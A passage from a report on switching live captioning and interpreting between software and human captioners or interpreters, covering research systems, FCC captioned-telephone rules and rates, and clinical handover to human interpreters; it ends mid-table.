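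These were recorded clips, and the workers could take as long as they needed. During a live event, an untrained typist can't keep up with the speaker, so the realistic alternatives to editing are a stenographer, a respeaker or several typists. For a live service, it matters more whether an editor can fix errors as fast as they appear. Workers in the keyword experiment entered about 6.7 valid corrections a minute. If the speaker says 150 words a minute, an editor working at that rate could keep up with a WER of about 4.5%, provided they notice every error. A recogniser with a WER well below the 30% threshold can therefore still make far more errors than one untrained editor can fix.

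Even captions with very few errors can need a lot of editing when the standard is high. *CAST* (2026) describes a captioning system for entertainment television whose output goes to editors before broadcast. Its word error rate was 5.4%, and editors spent about 3.7 hours on each hour of programme. With an older system at 7.0%, they spent 4.2 hours. Captions finished before broadcast also need suitable timing and line breaks, so live editors would have less to do. But live editors have only one hour for each hour of speech, so they must leave many imperfections uncorrected.

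In good conditions, current recognisers usually have a word error rate (WER) far below the 30% limit, so starting again is rarely worth considering. But with several people talking in the background, all eleven recognisers that Mansoor and colleagues tested had a WER above 38%. Because people are slow to abandon bad text, the service should estimate the error rate itself and bring in a respeaker or stenographer when the rate is too high for editing to be worthwhile.

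### Filling a captioner's gaps

A language model could reduce the editor's work by making some of the corrections. Wu, Kleiver and Jain (2025), in *CARTGPT*, applied this idea to captions from stenographers, so that software fills the gaps a person leaves. Ten captioners described four kinds of error to them:

- speech they could not hear or make out, which they mark "[inaudible]" or "[indiscernible]"
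- words they missed for other reasons, such as speed, which they mark "(?)"
- wrong key presses that produce visible nonsense, such as "SPBRO/A" instead of "intro"
- wrong key presses that produce real words, such as "lab board of directors" instead of "labrador"

The program searches the captioner's text for the first three and replaces each with a placeholder. It then gives GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the two latest paragraphs of captions and a Whisper transcript of the same speech. GPT-4 is told to fill in the placeholders and change nothing else. It sometimes rewrote other words, so a final step restores the captioner's wording outside the placeholders.

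This design relies on the captioner's marks to show where the captions may be wrong. It therefore works well for gaps that the captioner noticed, but errors that the captioner missed, such as "lab board of directors", stay on the screen. Wu and colleagues excluded such errors because they can be hard to identify from the text alone.

They tested the program on 39.7 hours of talks, lectures, medical interviews and telephone calls with added noise. Three captioners transcribed all of it with an average accuracy of 83.4%, well below the 98% or more usual in good conditions. Whisper's accuracy was 71.7%. The combined captions were 89.0% accurate, with about a third fewer errors than the captioners' own. Gains were larger on technical subjects than in casual conversation. Sixteen deaf and hard-of-hearing participants rated their comprehension at 4.4 out of 5 with the program and 3.7 without it.

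The program added something with no basis in the speech in 6% of the segments it corrected. This figure does not appear to include words that GPT-4 copied from a wrong Whisper transcript, so the share of segments with any error is probably higher. Using the program still seems worthwhile in most conversations despite these errors. As described earlier, Huang and colleagues estimated that showing a word is better than leaving a blank if the word has at least a 25% chance of being right.

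In a medical consultation, however, a patient who reads "take [inaudible] tablets" knows to ask how many, but has no reason to ask if GPT-4 has filled the gap with "four". Participants wanted the display to mark the words GPT-4 had supplied and let them switch back to the original captions, which would restore some of the warning the gap gave. The service could also leave a gap open whenever the missing word might be a number, a name or a negation. Wu and colleagues suggest letting captioners or readers accept or reject each change, although a captioner already struggling to keep up would have little time for this.

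Language models can also correct recogniser output, but then no person has marked the gaps. In work on disordered speech, Hernandez and colleagues gave a language model each word's confidence score so that it would concentrate on the uncertain words. This reduced unnecessary changes, but the model is likely to leave errors that the recogniser scored as confident, as would an operator who checks only flagged words.

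### Learning from corrections

In most editing tools, a correction fixes one word and does nothing to prevent later errors. Tools could do better in lectures, where technical terms recur. Gaur and colleagues examined 23 computer science lectures and found that 43% of the most distinctive terms were missing from a standard recogniser's vocabulary. About 60% of the occurrences of missing words were repeats. The researchers proposed that once an editor has typed a word, the software should detect it when it is spoken again and correct the caption automatically. This could also repeat an editor's mistake, such as a misspelled name, through the rest of the lecture, so editors need a way to withdraw a correction.

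*EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2026) uses corrections to retrain a speech recogniser for one speaker. The system is for deaf and hard-of-hearing people who speak, since recognisers often transcribe their speech badly. A hearing partner watches the live captions and corrects words or marks them as uncertain. The speaker can approve, change or reverse each correction. For each corrected word, GPT-4 then writes a short clause that contains it. If the partner changed "fok" to "fork", the clause might be about picking up a fork from a table. The speaker records as many of these clauses as they wish, and the system uses the recordings to retrain a small version of Whisper. Retraining takes less than a minute, and the new version then produces the captions.

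Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers tested the system with six hearing partners. Each speaker read five scripts of about 600 words, with retraining after each of the first four. Median word error rate (WER) fell from 49.5% on the first script to 34.5% on the last, and WER fell for all 12 speakers. The order of the scripts varied between speakers, and the improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in script difficulty.

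The speakers recorded about four and a half minutes of clauses in a typical session, excluding time spent reading, repeating and waiting. Partners made an average of 72 corrections or marks. At these error rates, the first four scripts would have produced roughly 1,000 errors, so the partners corrected or marked only a small share. Some concentrated on words that the recogniser kept getting wrong, which makes sense if the aim is to train it.

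For every speaker in the study, the retrained recogniser beat both the original and one trained on other people's atypical speech. The study did not test a version trained on five minutes of ordinary reading by the same speaker, so the gain may come mostly from training on more of that person's speech. If so, the service could collect recordings in advance, and the partner would not have to make corrections. The test also used scripted reading, without the interruptions of a real conversation. The final WER was still above the level at which Gaur and colleagues found retyping faster than correcting.

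Participants said they would make the effort more readily for work meetings and technical discussions than for casual talk. They also worried that a partner might change their meaning. The speaker makes the final decision, but reviewing corrections during a conversation takes attention away from it. Some speakers preferred a partner who had known their voice for years, while one preferred a professional captioner.

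## How captioned telephone services switch between software and assistants

Captioned telephone service lets people who can speak but have trouble hearing listen to a call while reading captions of what the other person says. In the United States, telephone companies pay a share of their revenue into a fund, which pays caption providers for each minute of the internet-based service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, sets the rates and certifies the providers.

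Before 2020, assistants captioned every call, usually by respeaking the other party's words into a speech recogniser, according to the FCC's *TRS Fund Support for Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2024). The FCC had ruled in 2018 that software could caption calls without an assistant. Software alone captioned about 15% of call minutes in mid-2021 and 85% by December 2023.

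A call can now be captioned by an assistant, by software alone, or by both in turn if the provider switches during the call. Assistants respeak or type what is said, or correct a recogniser's output. In 2024, four providers were certified to use assistants: CaptionCall, ClearCaptions, Hamilton and InnoCaption. None of them used assistants for every call, and the other providers relied entirely on software.

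According to its 2026 summary in the Federal Register, the FCC believes that most users follow a call partly by ear. They may therefore notice some errors that a fully deaf reader would miss, which affects who is best placed to decide when a call needs an assistant.

### How a switching system chooses

A patent application from Sorenson, an affiliate of CaptionCall, describes several ways to choose between software and an assistant. In the version on USPTO.report, a program called the selector controls three switches. One sends the call's audio to an assistant who respeaks it, another sends it to a speech recogniser, and the third controls which captions the user sees. Because the switches work separately, the assistant and the recogniser can caption the same speech for a while.

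The selector can use the software's estimated accuracy, its average word confidence and whether an assistant is free. It can also compare the scores of the recogniser's two best versions of a sentence, since a small difference means the choice between them was uncertain. While an assistant is on the call, the selector can measure how closely the assistant's transcript matches the software's.

| Start of the call | Signal | Response |
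|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Estimated error rate rises above a threshold | Add an assistant or switch to one |
| Assistant, with software running in parallel | The two transcripts agree closely enough | Switch to software |
| Software, with an assistant correcting it | Corrections or estimated errors fall below a threshold | Release the assistant |
| Software alone | A new speaker joins | Switch to an assistant |
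| Before captioning begins | Features of this call and earlier calls with the same people | Choose software, an assistant or both |

The selector can also merge the two transcripts instead of choosing between them.

Starting with software uses the least labour, but it depends on the software's estimate of its own errors, which may not count missing words. Running software alongside an assistant tests the software better on a particular speaker, because the two transcripts will differ wherever the assistant captions a word that the software left out.

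Agreement between the two transcripts is only indirect evidence of accuracy. An assistant who respeaks also depends on a recogniser, so an unfamiliar surname may come out wrong in both. The comparison also ends when the assistant leaves. If the other party then walks into a noisy street, the selector has to rely on the software's own estimates or other features of the call.

A brief trial can also mislead by chance. If the transcripts would differ on 6% of words over a long call, the rate measured in a 300-word sample would still typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. Collecting 300 words takes four minutes if the other party speaks at 150 words a minute for half the call, so many short calls would end before the software could take over.

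Counting corrections has a different weakness. An assistant may make few corrections because there are few errors or because many go unnoticed. In a study by Kuhn and colleagues, German volunteers removed only a third of the errors. If an assistant did the same with a recogniser that got 9% of words wrong, the correction rate would be 3%. A rule that released the assistant when the correction rate was below 4% would then release them while 6% of words were still wrong.

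Ultratec, another captioned telephone company, owns the patent by Colwell and colleagues for a design in which an assistant corrects words in a buffer before the user receives them. With this design, the service doesn't have to decide whether software is good enough for the whole call, but the assistant has to follow easy calls as well as difficult ones, whereas Sorenson's methods are meant to release assistants from calls that don't need them.

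At least one provider, ClearCaptions, uses software called ODIN to switch between captioning software and an assistant when it predicts that the captioning software will do badly. TDI, NAD and HLAA, three groups that represent deaf and hard-of-hearing people, describe ODIN in a 2024 filing, *Reply Comments of Accessibility Organizations*.

### Joining the two transcripts

A poorly timed switch can lose or repeat words because assistants and software work at different speeds. In Sorenson's example, the assistant's captions appear four seconds after the speech and the software's after one. Switching immediately from the assistant to the software would skip about three seconds of speech, and switching the other way would repeat about as much. In its application, Sorenson suggests waiting those three seconds before using the software's captions.

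A fixed wait can only be approximate, since an assistant's delay varies. Sorenson therefore also describes a program that looks for a passage that appears in both transcripts. In this example, the software is ahead of the assistant:

| Source | Before the difference | Difference | Shared ending | Later words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | going to stop | worry about | what you think. I hope that | already captioned |
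| Assistant | going to stop | worrying | what you think. I hope that | not yet captioned |

One suggested rule requires at least nine matching words and no more than two differences. This passage just qualifies, with nine matching words and two differences ("worry" for "worrying" and the extra "about"). The program shows the assistant's captions up to "I hope that" and then continues with the software's next words. It could also wait for a silence, when neither transcript has new words.

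When the software makes many errors, the program may not find nine matching words, so the user has to wait longer for the assistant's captions just when they are most needed. The application also gives a looser rule, under which at least five words must match, errors can affect no more than 25% of the passage, and the final word must be the same in both versions. This allows a faster switch but increases the risk of joining the transcripts at the wrong place.

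An assistant who takes over from software also needs to know what the call is about. The assistant's screen can show the software's recent captions or a summary of them, and the system can play back recent audio. Alternatively, the assistant can edit the software's captions for a while, then signal when to switch.

Sorenson's design is meant to hide the switch between software and assistant from the user. This makes the captions easier to follow, but a user who does not know that an assistant has left may trust the software's captions too much. A small label on the screen could show whether software or an assistant is captioning without interrupting the text.

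### When no assistant is free

In August 2021, the FCC gave CaptionCall conditional certification to add software captions, which the company planned to introduce under the overflow rule mentioned earlier. Under that rule, a call on a bad line can get software because it came at a busy time, while a clear call at a quieter time gets an assistant.

Suppose a provider has 100 calls in progress and 40 assistants, and 30 of the calls are difficult for software. If assistants take calls regardless of difficulty, about 12 of the difficult calls will get an assistant and 18 will not. If the provider could identify the difficult calls perfectly and assign assistants to them first, all 30 would get one and ten assistants would be free. If it identified only 20 of them, at most ten would go without an assistant.

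Overflow routing gives callers captions when they would otherwise have to wait for an assistant, and it does not rely on uncertain estimates of accuracy. But it gives the provider no reason to move an assistant from an easy call to a difficult one.

CaptionCall's evidence for its software was limited. Noble copied part of an FCC document on the application to a mailing list. According to the document, the software met the standard of 60 words a minute, which is low because people usually speak more than twice as fast. In the company's own tests, captions appeared on average less than two seconds after a phrase ended. The FCC emphasised that this delay was measured from the end of the phrase. If a phrase lasts four seconds and its captions appear two seconds after it ends, the first word appears about six seconds after the speaker began.

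### A right to ask for an assistant

In May 2024, TDI, NAD and HLAA petitioned the FCC to give users the right to choose an assistant at the start of a call or switch to one at any point. They also asked it to stop certifying software-only providers until it had made the new rule, and to finish developing standards for caption quality.

TDI, NAD and HLAA argue that competition between providers does not help a user whose captions fail during a call, because the user cannot change providers without hanging up. People in prisons or emergency shelters may have to use a provider somebody else has chosen. The groups also argue that average accuracy does not show which callers get bad captions, since recognisers do worse with some dialects, accents and medical conditions, and in noisy places.

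Several companies that caption calls supported the idea. Communications Daily (2024), a trade publication, reported that Ultratec and CapTel considered software unable to serve users "on all calls under the full range of real-world circumstances" and supported a pause in new software-only certifications. CaptionCall agreed that some calls needed an assistant but wanted flexibility in how providers met any new requirement. Hamilton also supported letting users switch.

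ClearCaptions agreed that software could not handle every call but opposed letting users choose between software and an assistant. It argued that the choice might confuse some users, especially older ones, and that users might not know whether an assistant would do better. It reported that 89% of the software-captioned calls it evaluated in June 2021 reached 95% accuracy. Even at 95%, captions for someone speaking 150 words a minute would contain seven or eight wrong words a minute.

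Nagish, a software-only provider, reported average accuracy of 95% in laboratory tests. It argued that users could already choose a provider with assistants, and that every software-only company would face the fixed cost of hiring and training its own assistants. CaptionCall offered to explore selling assistants' services to such companies, which would lower that cost and bring CaptionCall new business. The companies' positions therefore partly matched their commercial interests, although ClearCaptions opposed the petition despite employing assistants.

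Whether the user or the software is better placed to call in an assistant depends on the kind of error. Users can tell when captions are unintelligible or stop while someone is still speaking, but they may not suspect a fluent caption that is wrong. Software might detect that kind of error by comparing the output of two recognisers, though the user might notice a failure that both recognisers miss. A service could therefore bring in an assistant when either the software or the user detects a possible error.

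There is also some evidence that providers, following their own rules, use assistants less than users want. The FCC found that, in December 2023, assistants handled a substantially larger share of minutes at providers that let users choose than at those that decided for them. The FCC did not compare the accuracy of the calls, so this does not show that the users chose well. Even users who had a choice were increasingly selecting software.

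TDI, NAD and HLAA also expected that users' requests for an assistant would show providers where their software was failing. Records of those requests would be useful, but they would not include errors that users failed to notice.

### Comparing software with assistants

The FCC's 2018 decision to allow software-only captions relied on a study by MITRE, a research organisation. TDI, NAD and HLAA call that study flawed and object that the FCC decided without first inviting public comment. The Clear2Connect Coalition (2019) had already argued that the FCC should not certify software-only providers until it had uniform ways to measure quality. It warned that software-only captions could harm accuracy and privacy, and work less well for some groups of speakers.

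MITRE also runs the FCC's National Test Lab, which had tested both forms of CaptionCall's service by April 2021. *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), an FCC proposal from January, summarizes the lab's results more generally, saying that software usually matches or exceeds captioned telephone providers' combined results for "speed or accuracy". That wording doesn't specify whether a given system was more accurate or only faster. Combined results can also hide poor performance with particular speakers or on bad lines, which are the calls where a switching system has to make the right decision.

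A more informative comparison would require calls of realistic length and language, larger samples that represent actual users, and tests in which both parties can hear the conversation, according to recommendations on the FCC's website. Sound matters because a user who hears part of a sentence may be able to repair a caption that would mislead someone who can only read it. Late captions may also be harder to use when they no longer match what the person is hearing.

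Researchers could test a switching rule directly by captioning the same calls with both software and assistants, then checking how often the rule chose the better captions and how many words were lost during each switch. Comparing the average accuracy of the two methods would not be enough, because software could be more accurate on average even if assistants were better on every call the rule sends to them.

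### What each minute pays

The FCC used to pay the same rate whether an assistant or software captioned a call. It introduced separate rates in November 2024. The current rates come from a June order with the same title as the January proposal, the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026).

| Period | Software only, per minute | With an assistant, per minute | Difference |
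|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 – October 2024 | $1.30 | $1.30 | $0.00 |
| November 2024 – June 2025 | $1.17 | $1.35 | $0.18 |
| July 2025 – June 2026 | $1.05 | $1.40 | $0.35 |
| July 2026 – June 2027 | $0.95 | $1.45 | $0.50 |

Providers now receive an extra 23 cents for each assisted minute if the assistant earns at least $18.38 an hour. The supplement began at 21 cents with a minimum wage of $17.20 an hour. The FCC introduced it because higher pay would probably improve the quality of assistants' work.

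The single rate of $1.30 a minute gave providers a strong reason to use software, even when a user would have preferred an assistant. On average in 2023, a software-only minute cost them 60 cents and left them 70 cents, while an assisted minute cost $1.04 and left them 26 cents.

Separate rates have reduced that incentive but have probably not reversed it. The FCC estimated average costs per minute for 2023 and 2024 at 63 cents for software and $1.23 with an assistant. If software costs have not changed, the current rate leaves providers a margin of 32 cents a minute. The FCC set the assisted rate to leave a margin of about a tenth of the cost, which is now roughly 13 cents a minute if costs have risen as fast as the rate. It expected software to keep the larger average margin in cents.

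Some providers could instead have an incentive to add assistants to calls that do not need them. An extra 50 cents a minute is worth $30 for each hour of captioned speech. An assistant who earned $15 an hour and spent half of that time captioning would also cost $30 in wages per captioned hour, so a provider that paid less or kept its assistants busier could profit. The FCC has reserved the right to change the rates if providers add assistants without making captions much more accurate.

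That would be hard to judge, because the service has no official accuracy standard. Malloy makes this point in *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics Working Group Final Report*, which presents a framework that MITRE's working group completed in 2024. Several companies wanted the FCC to adopt quality standards before changing the rates. The FCC refused to wait because it already knew it was paying far more for software captioning than it cost to provide.

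The payment rules also affect which kinds of human review make financial sense. A minute counts as assisted only if one assistant is actively working on that call, whether by respeaking, typing or correcting the recogniser's output. The provider can claim the higher rate for just the part of the call when the assistant is present, so the rules suit switching during a call.

An assistant who checks flagged words on several calls at once, or who only watches the captions without correcting them, does not qualify for the higher rate. If one assistant earning $18.38 an hour reviewed flags from four continuous calls, the wages would come to about eight cents per call minute, but each call would still earn only the software rate. The provider would have to pay for the extra accuracy out of its own margin, even though this arrangement might catch the most harmful errors at low cost.

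### What the FCC did in 2026

In its January proposal, the FCC asked whether IP Relay, a service related to captioned calling, should always offer an assistant. IP Relay users type what they want to say, an assistant or a synthetic voice speaks it to the other party, and the reply comes back as text. The proposal did not include the right to an assistant that the petitioners wanted for captioned calls. The FCC mentioned their petition only in a footnote, as a similar idea, and does not appear to have ruled on it since.

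IP Relay presents another payment problem, because some providers offer it in the same app as captioned telephone service. From July 2026, the FCC pays $2.27 a minute for IP Relay, more than twice the rate for software-only captions, although both can use the same recogniser. In the Federal Register notice, the FCC asks whether a provider should receive the higher rate only if its records show that the user used the synthetic voice. It also asks whether IP Relay captions should meet a stricter accuracy standard, since most IP Relay users depend on the text alone.

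The proposal would also end providers' annual compliance reports and complaint summaries. Providers would still have to keep complaint records and produce them on request. The FCC considers the annual filings an unnecessary burden, but without them it would need to know when to request the records.

The FCC has kept providers without assistants in the market. *Extension of Conditional Certification of Rogervoice SAS* (2026) renewed that company's certification until January 2027. *Extension of Conditional Certification of Global Caption, Inc* (2026) extended that company's certification to caption calls in prisons and jails until June 2027. Neither company was among the four certified to use assistants in 2024. If Global Caption still has none, prisoners whose captions fail may be unable to switch to an assistant or choose another provider.

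## How AI interpreting hands a conversation to a human interpreter

When a captioned call switches from software to an assistant, the user can often still follow some of what the other party says by ear. In AI interpreting, the two parties share no language, so anyone who takes over must know both languages. The organisation can assign a human interpreter in advance because of the subject, a participant can ask for one, or the software can call one when it detects that its output is doubtful.

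### Assigning a person before the session

The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force's *Interpreting with Integrity* (2024), a presentation by a coalition from the interpreting industry, gives a decision model with up to three questions:

1. Is the encounter low-risk? If not, use a human interpreter.
2. Is the content simple? If so, use AI interpreting.
3. If the content is complex, can the AI handle it? If so, use AI with human oversight. If not, use a human interpreter.

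Under this model, a discussion of surgery goes to a person at the first question, and a call to move an appointment goes to the software at the second. The diagram adds human oversight to such simple calls, but the written steps do not. This affects staffing, because live oversight would need someone on duty for every routine call. The presentation also lists checking after the event as human validation, but that is too late for a handover.

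Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, a report for the California Health Care Foundation, sketches a similar scheme with examples.

| Human interpreter required | AI with human review | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to surgery | Discharge instructions for a complex condition | Scheduling an appointment |
| Emergency care for a stroke or heart attack | Preparing for a colonoscopy | Directions to a department |
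| A new cancer diagnosis | Routine follow-up with a family doctor | Messages about non-urgent matters |

For a routine follow-up, Haynes suggests that AI could interpret if the clinician can easily reach a human interpreter.

In a survey the task force launched in late 2023, 54% of 243 end-users thought automated interpreting was mostly or totally suitable for low-risk conversations, and 16% thought so for high-risk ones. These opinions concern older systems, but they support asking about risk first.

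A conversation can become riskier when the subject changes. BIG Language Solutions' *Real-Time AI Interpretation* (2026) gives the example of a patient who asks where to go, then mentions chest pain. MultiLingual's *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release "AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit"* describes a checklist that the task force developed with a sign-language group. Organisations using the checklist therefore define when a human interpreter takes over, as well as scoring each use by risk.

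Software can also apply risk categories during a conversation. According to Haynes, the start-up Opalite Health automatically flags medium-risk and high-risk content for human review, and staff can correct translations as they appear. These flags depend on the subject rather than on how uncertain the translation is, so they would miss a wrong appointment time.

### Letting a participant ask

LanguageLine Solutions, a large American interpreting company, lets users of its AI interpreter switch to a human by pressing 0 or saying a phrase such as "I need a live interpreter". The company says that more than 25,000 human interpreters support the service, covering the AI's ten languages at all hours. It promises that the switch will not disrupt the conversation, but gives no waiting times. Boostlingo's *AI Interpreting, Proven Accuracy* advertises a one-tap switch.

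A patient can use such a feature only if they know software is interpreting and a human interpreter is available. The LanguageLine announcement gives its example phrase only in English, which would be little use to a patient who doesn't speak English. The software could begin by explaining the 0 key in the patient's language. AUSIT's *Position Statement on AI in Translation Interpreting* (2025), from the Australian professional body, says providers must tell clients when they use AI, so that clients can choose a human instead.

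According to Heldenberg (2026) in *Human Escalation*, the patient or clinician on most platforms has to trigger the switch manually. The AI session then ends, and the conversation starts again with a human interpreter who receives none of its history, so the patient may have to repeat medical details. Heldenberg runs No Barrier, which sells AI medical interpreting, so he has a commercial interest in how buyers see its competitors. He says that No Barrier offers a human interpreter on demand within the same platform, but he does not say that its interpreters receive the earlier conversation.

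Heldenberg reports that the most common reason for switching to a human interpreter is that the patient prefers a person. He also argues that staff will hesitate to call an interpreter if their institution treats doing so as an exception. A clinic could reduce that hesitation by making the switch a standard step for certain subjects, so a receptionist does not have to justify each request.

### Automatic signals of doubt

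Some companies advertise automatic handover, but no interpreting service appears to have published what triggers it, at what threshold, or how often the trigger is right. LanguageLine says its AI can recognise when a call needs a person, but does not name the signal. Boostlingo's *AI Interpreter (Beta)* promises a live interpreter when the AI "hits its limit", but does not define the limit. BIG Language Solutions' *BIG's Approach to Excellence in AI Interpretation* describes confidence monitoring as something the company plans to do. A service may use a signal that it keeps private. Language Line Services has held a patent on quality control for machine interpreting since 2020 (Cordell, D'Penha and Berke, *Quality control configuration for machine interpretation sessions*), but a patent does not show how a current product works.

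Fantinuoli sketches a rule that a developer could give to a language model. If recognition confidence is below 0.75 or estimated translation quality is below 0.6, the model should paraphrase cautiously, add a hedge such as "approximately", or leave out the doubtful words. The thresholds are illustrative, and the rule has no step for calling in a human interpreter. In a clinic, leaving out a doubtful word could be worse than guessing if the word was "not". It would be safer to bring in an interpreter whenever a score is low and the subject is medical.

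### Why neither party can judge the translation

When a patient speaks only Spanish and a clinic receptionist speaks only English, neither can compare what the other said with the AI's interpretation of it. Finding an error requires someone who understands both languages.

People can notice some translation errors from the reply. If the patient asks about Tuesday and the receptionist answers about Thursday, both will notice that something is wrong. Other errors can go unnoticed because the reply makes sense. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) gives the example of a patient who uses an idiom for tightness in the chest. The software translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the clinician decides that further tests can wait. A professional interpreter who was unsure of the idiom would have asked what the patient meant.

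A small number of requests for a human interpreter is poor evidence that the translations are accurate, because a word like "discomfort" would not prompt a request.

### A clinic call that turns to chest pain

Suppose a patient calls a clinic to move an appointment. The call is simple and low-risk, so the clinic uses AI interpreting. While discussing dates, the patient says that her chest has felt tight since yesterday, but the AI tells the receptionist that she has had "some discomfort in her chest".

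The receptionist can't tell that the translation is too mild, but the word "chest" should be enough reason to get help. A clinic can tell its staff to bring in a nurse and an interpreter whenever a caller mentions the chest, breathing or heavy bleeding. The software could also search the transcripts in both languages for these words, which would help if the translation had left out "chest" altogether. If the patient used an idiom that names no part of the body, both checks could fail and the receptionist might book a later appointment.

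The booking stops, but the medical response should not wait for the human interpreter. The receptionist can fetch a nurse while the system calls the interpreter. The AI should keep interpreting until the interpreter is on the line, because simple questions such as "Are you alone?" can't wait.

Without an integrated system, the patient may hear nothing while staff reach an interpreter. Under Washington State Department of Health's *Using telephone interpretation services*, staff put the caller on hold, call the interpreting service on a new line, enter an account number and select a language. They join the two calls once the interpreter answers. A patient with chest pain who speaks little English might hang up during the silence, so the hold message should be in her language.

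Published measurements of how long it takes to bring in a human interpreter are hard to find. Interpreting companies report an average speed of answer, but CLI, one such company, defines it to exclude time spent in automated phone menus. Suppose the receptionist needs 25 seconds to dial and get through the menu, the interpreter answers 15 seconds later, and joining and briefing take another 20. The company would report 15 seconds, but the patient would have waited a minute. Companies also calculate the figure differently, so a clinic should time the whole handover itself, from the decision to switch until the interpreter's first useful sentence.

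A short briefing could give the interpreter the patient's language and dialect, who is on the call, why the clinic wants a person, and the last few exchanges in both languages. Boostlingo produces a transcript and summary of every AI call, but presents them as records, not as a briefing for an interpreter who joins partway through. A summary in English alone would be risky because it would repeat the word "discomfort". The interpreter needs the patient's original words, preferably as audio, since the transcript may also be wrong.

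To find earlier errors, the interpreter first asks the patient to describe the symptom again, without suggesting a word for it. The nurse then states what the clinic has understood so far, and the interpreter interprets this for the patient, who can now check what the clinic heard for the first time in the call. The interpreter should also ask the patient what she thinks the clinic told her, because the software may have mistranslated the receptionist too. If time is short, the nurse and interpreter should start with the symptom, when it began, medicines, allergies and any instruction the patient may already be following.

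Correcting the words is not enough if somebody has acted on them. If the receptionist has moved the appointment to next month, the clinic has to reverse that as well. The record should show when the software was interpreting and when the human interpreter took over. Otherwise, an interpreter who joined in the third minute might have to answer for a mistake in the first. Vlachopoulos (2026) warns in *The Loop We Didn't Choose* that people who supervise AI can end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

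### Entering a conference speech

Speakers in a clinic can stop and wait for an interpreter, but a conference speaker usually carries on, so a standby interpreter has to take over mid-speech.

As on a captioned call, an immediate switch can skip or repeat words because the software and the interpreter are at different points in the speech. The software could finish its current sentence first, but the interpreter would then have to remember more of the speech while waiting. If the software has fallen minutes behind, as the system that Xue and colleagues tested did in Japanese, the interpreter can only summarise what the audience missed and continue from what the speaker is saying now.

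Captioned telephone services can find a good point to switch by looking for matching words in two transcripts. This works less well in interpreting, because a person and a machine rarely translate a sentence in the same words. The end of a sentence or a pause is probably a better point to switch.

A standby interpreter also needs to have followed the speech from the beginning. Someone who joins partway through may not know what "this proposal" refers to, or which translation of a technical term the audience has been hearing.

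Following the speech would also let the interpreter notice problems that no confidence score would reveal. In *Beyond linguistic fluency*, Arzik Erzurumlu (2026) recalls interpreting at the 2026 NATO summit when Donald Trump called Iran the "Islamic Republic of Japan". Software could have recognised and translated every word correctly, so it would not have alerted an interpreter. According to Fantinuoli, professional interpreters routinely correct such slips without comment.

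Research on conference interpreting has mostly compared people with machines, not tested a switch between them. Vlachopoulos summarises three such studies:

- At a simulated conference with a 40-minute lecture and questions, interpreters accredited by the European Union made the fewest errors, followed by students and then two commercial AI systems. The systems sometimes switched language at random.
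- Among 56 journalists who followed a press conference in Japan, those who heard a human interpreter scored 4.5 out of 10 for comprehension, against 3.7 for those who heard AI.
- In speeches from the European Parliament, a human interpreter made 49 errors and an AI system made 28. Most of the human's errors were omissions. The AI omitted nothing but made more errors of meaning and terminology.

The parliamentary result suggests that a rule based on the number of errors could switch to a human interpreter at the wrong time, because an omission that keeps the speech easy to follow may do less harm than a fluent mistranslation. The scores from Japan also show that human interpreting does not guarantee understanding, since listeners who had it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

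### Handing over to a sign-language interpreter

A deaf patient who signs can't ask for a human interpreter by speaking a phrase, so an automated sign-language service would need a visible button or a signed request that its camera recognises. The interpreter who takes over has to appear on the screen, and the patient has to be looking at it. A nurse examining the patient may therefore have to stop until the interpreter is visible.

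In sign language, facial expression makes errors harder to detect. AUSIT warns that the data used to train AI may leave out facial expressions and other signals not made with the hands. Software trained on such data could recognise every hand sign and still miss part of the message, so its confidence in the signs would be a poor guide to whether it had captured the full meaning. MultiLingual's *CoSET SAFE AI Task Force Proposes a Risk Framework for Automated Interpreting* describes a "Deaf-Safe" principle, under which technology should widen access without creating dangerous miscommunication. The principle gives buyers a standard to aim for but does not specify how a live handover should work.

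### What Section 1557 requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in American health programmes, including those that receive federal money. Its language rules treat written translation and live interpreting differently. The table is based on the text of eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* as it stood in July 2026.

| | Written translation | Live interpreting |
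|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Use a qualified translator | Offer a qualified interpreter |
| Use of machines | A qualified human translator must review machine translation of critical, complex or technical text, or where accuracy is essential | No separate rule |
| Emergencies | No exception in the rule itself | An unqualified adult, or a child, may help until a qualified interpreter arrives |

The review duty refers to an "underlying text" and to "source documents or materials". *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, also describes machine translation as "text based". Human review therefore does not make AI interpreting lawful under the rule. When a patient needs interpreting, the organisation must offer a qualified interpreter, whatever software it also uses, though the patient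 may decline the offer.

To qualify, an interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages, interpret accurately and impartially, and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. This definition seems to assume a human but does not expressly exclude software. *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026), a lawyer's analysis, concludes that the federal rules neither clearly cover nor exclude AI.

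Some summaries overstate the rule. Nguyen extends the review duty to interpreting. Haynes reports that the regulator has ruled out AI as a substitute for human interpreters in clinical, legal and consent conversations, but the letter she cites contains no such statement. Heldenberg claims that the law requires every AI platform to support a switch to a human, but under Section 1557 the duty falls on the clinic or hospital, which could meet it by phoning an interpreter separately.

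In an emergency, the interpreter who arrives must confirm or supplement what the unqualified helper has interpreted. The 2024 letter, which is guidance and does not bind the public, takes a similar approach to software. If an ambulance worker has no other language help, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while finding a qualified interpreter, provided that a qualified translator checks the output as soon as practicable. In the chest-pain call, this would support using the AI briefly, but not if the clinic could reach an interpreter at once.

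When an interpreter joins remotely, the rule also requires clear sound, without lags or irregular pauses, and staff with enough training to set up the connection quickly. A clinic whose staff have never practised switching to a human interpreter may fail the training requirement.

California considered a more explicit law, Assembly Bill 1242, which according to Nguyen would have excluded AI without human review from the definition of a qualified interpreter. A committee held the bill in August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242*.

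### The California pilots

Haynes describes six organisations in California that were testing or considering AI for language access. Their work was almost entirely on written text.

| Organisation | Use of AI | Live interpreting |
|---|---|---|
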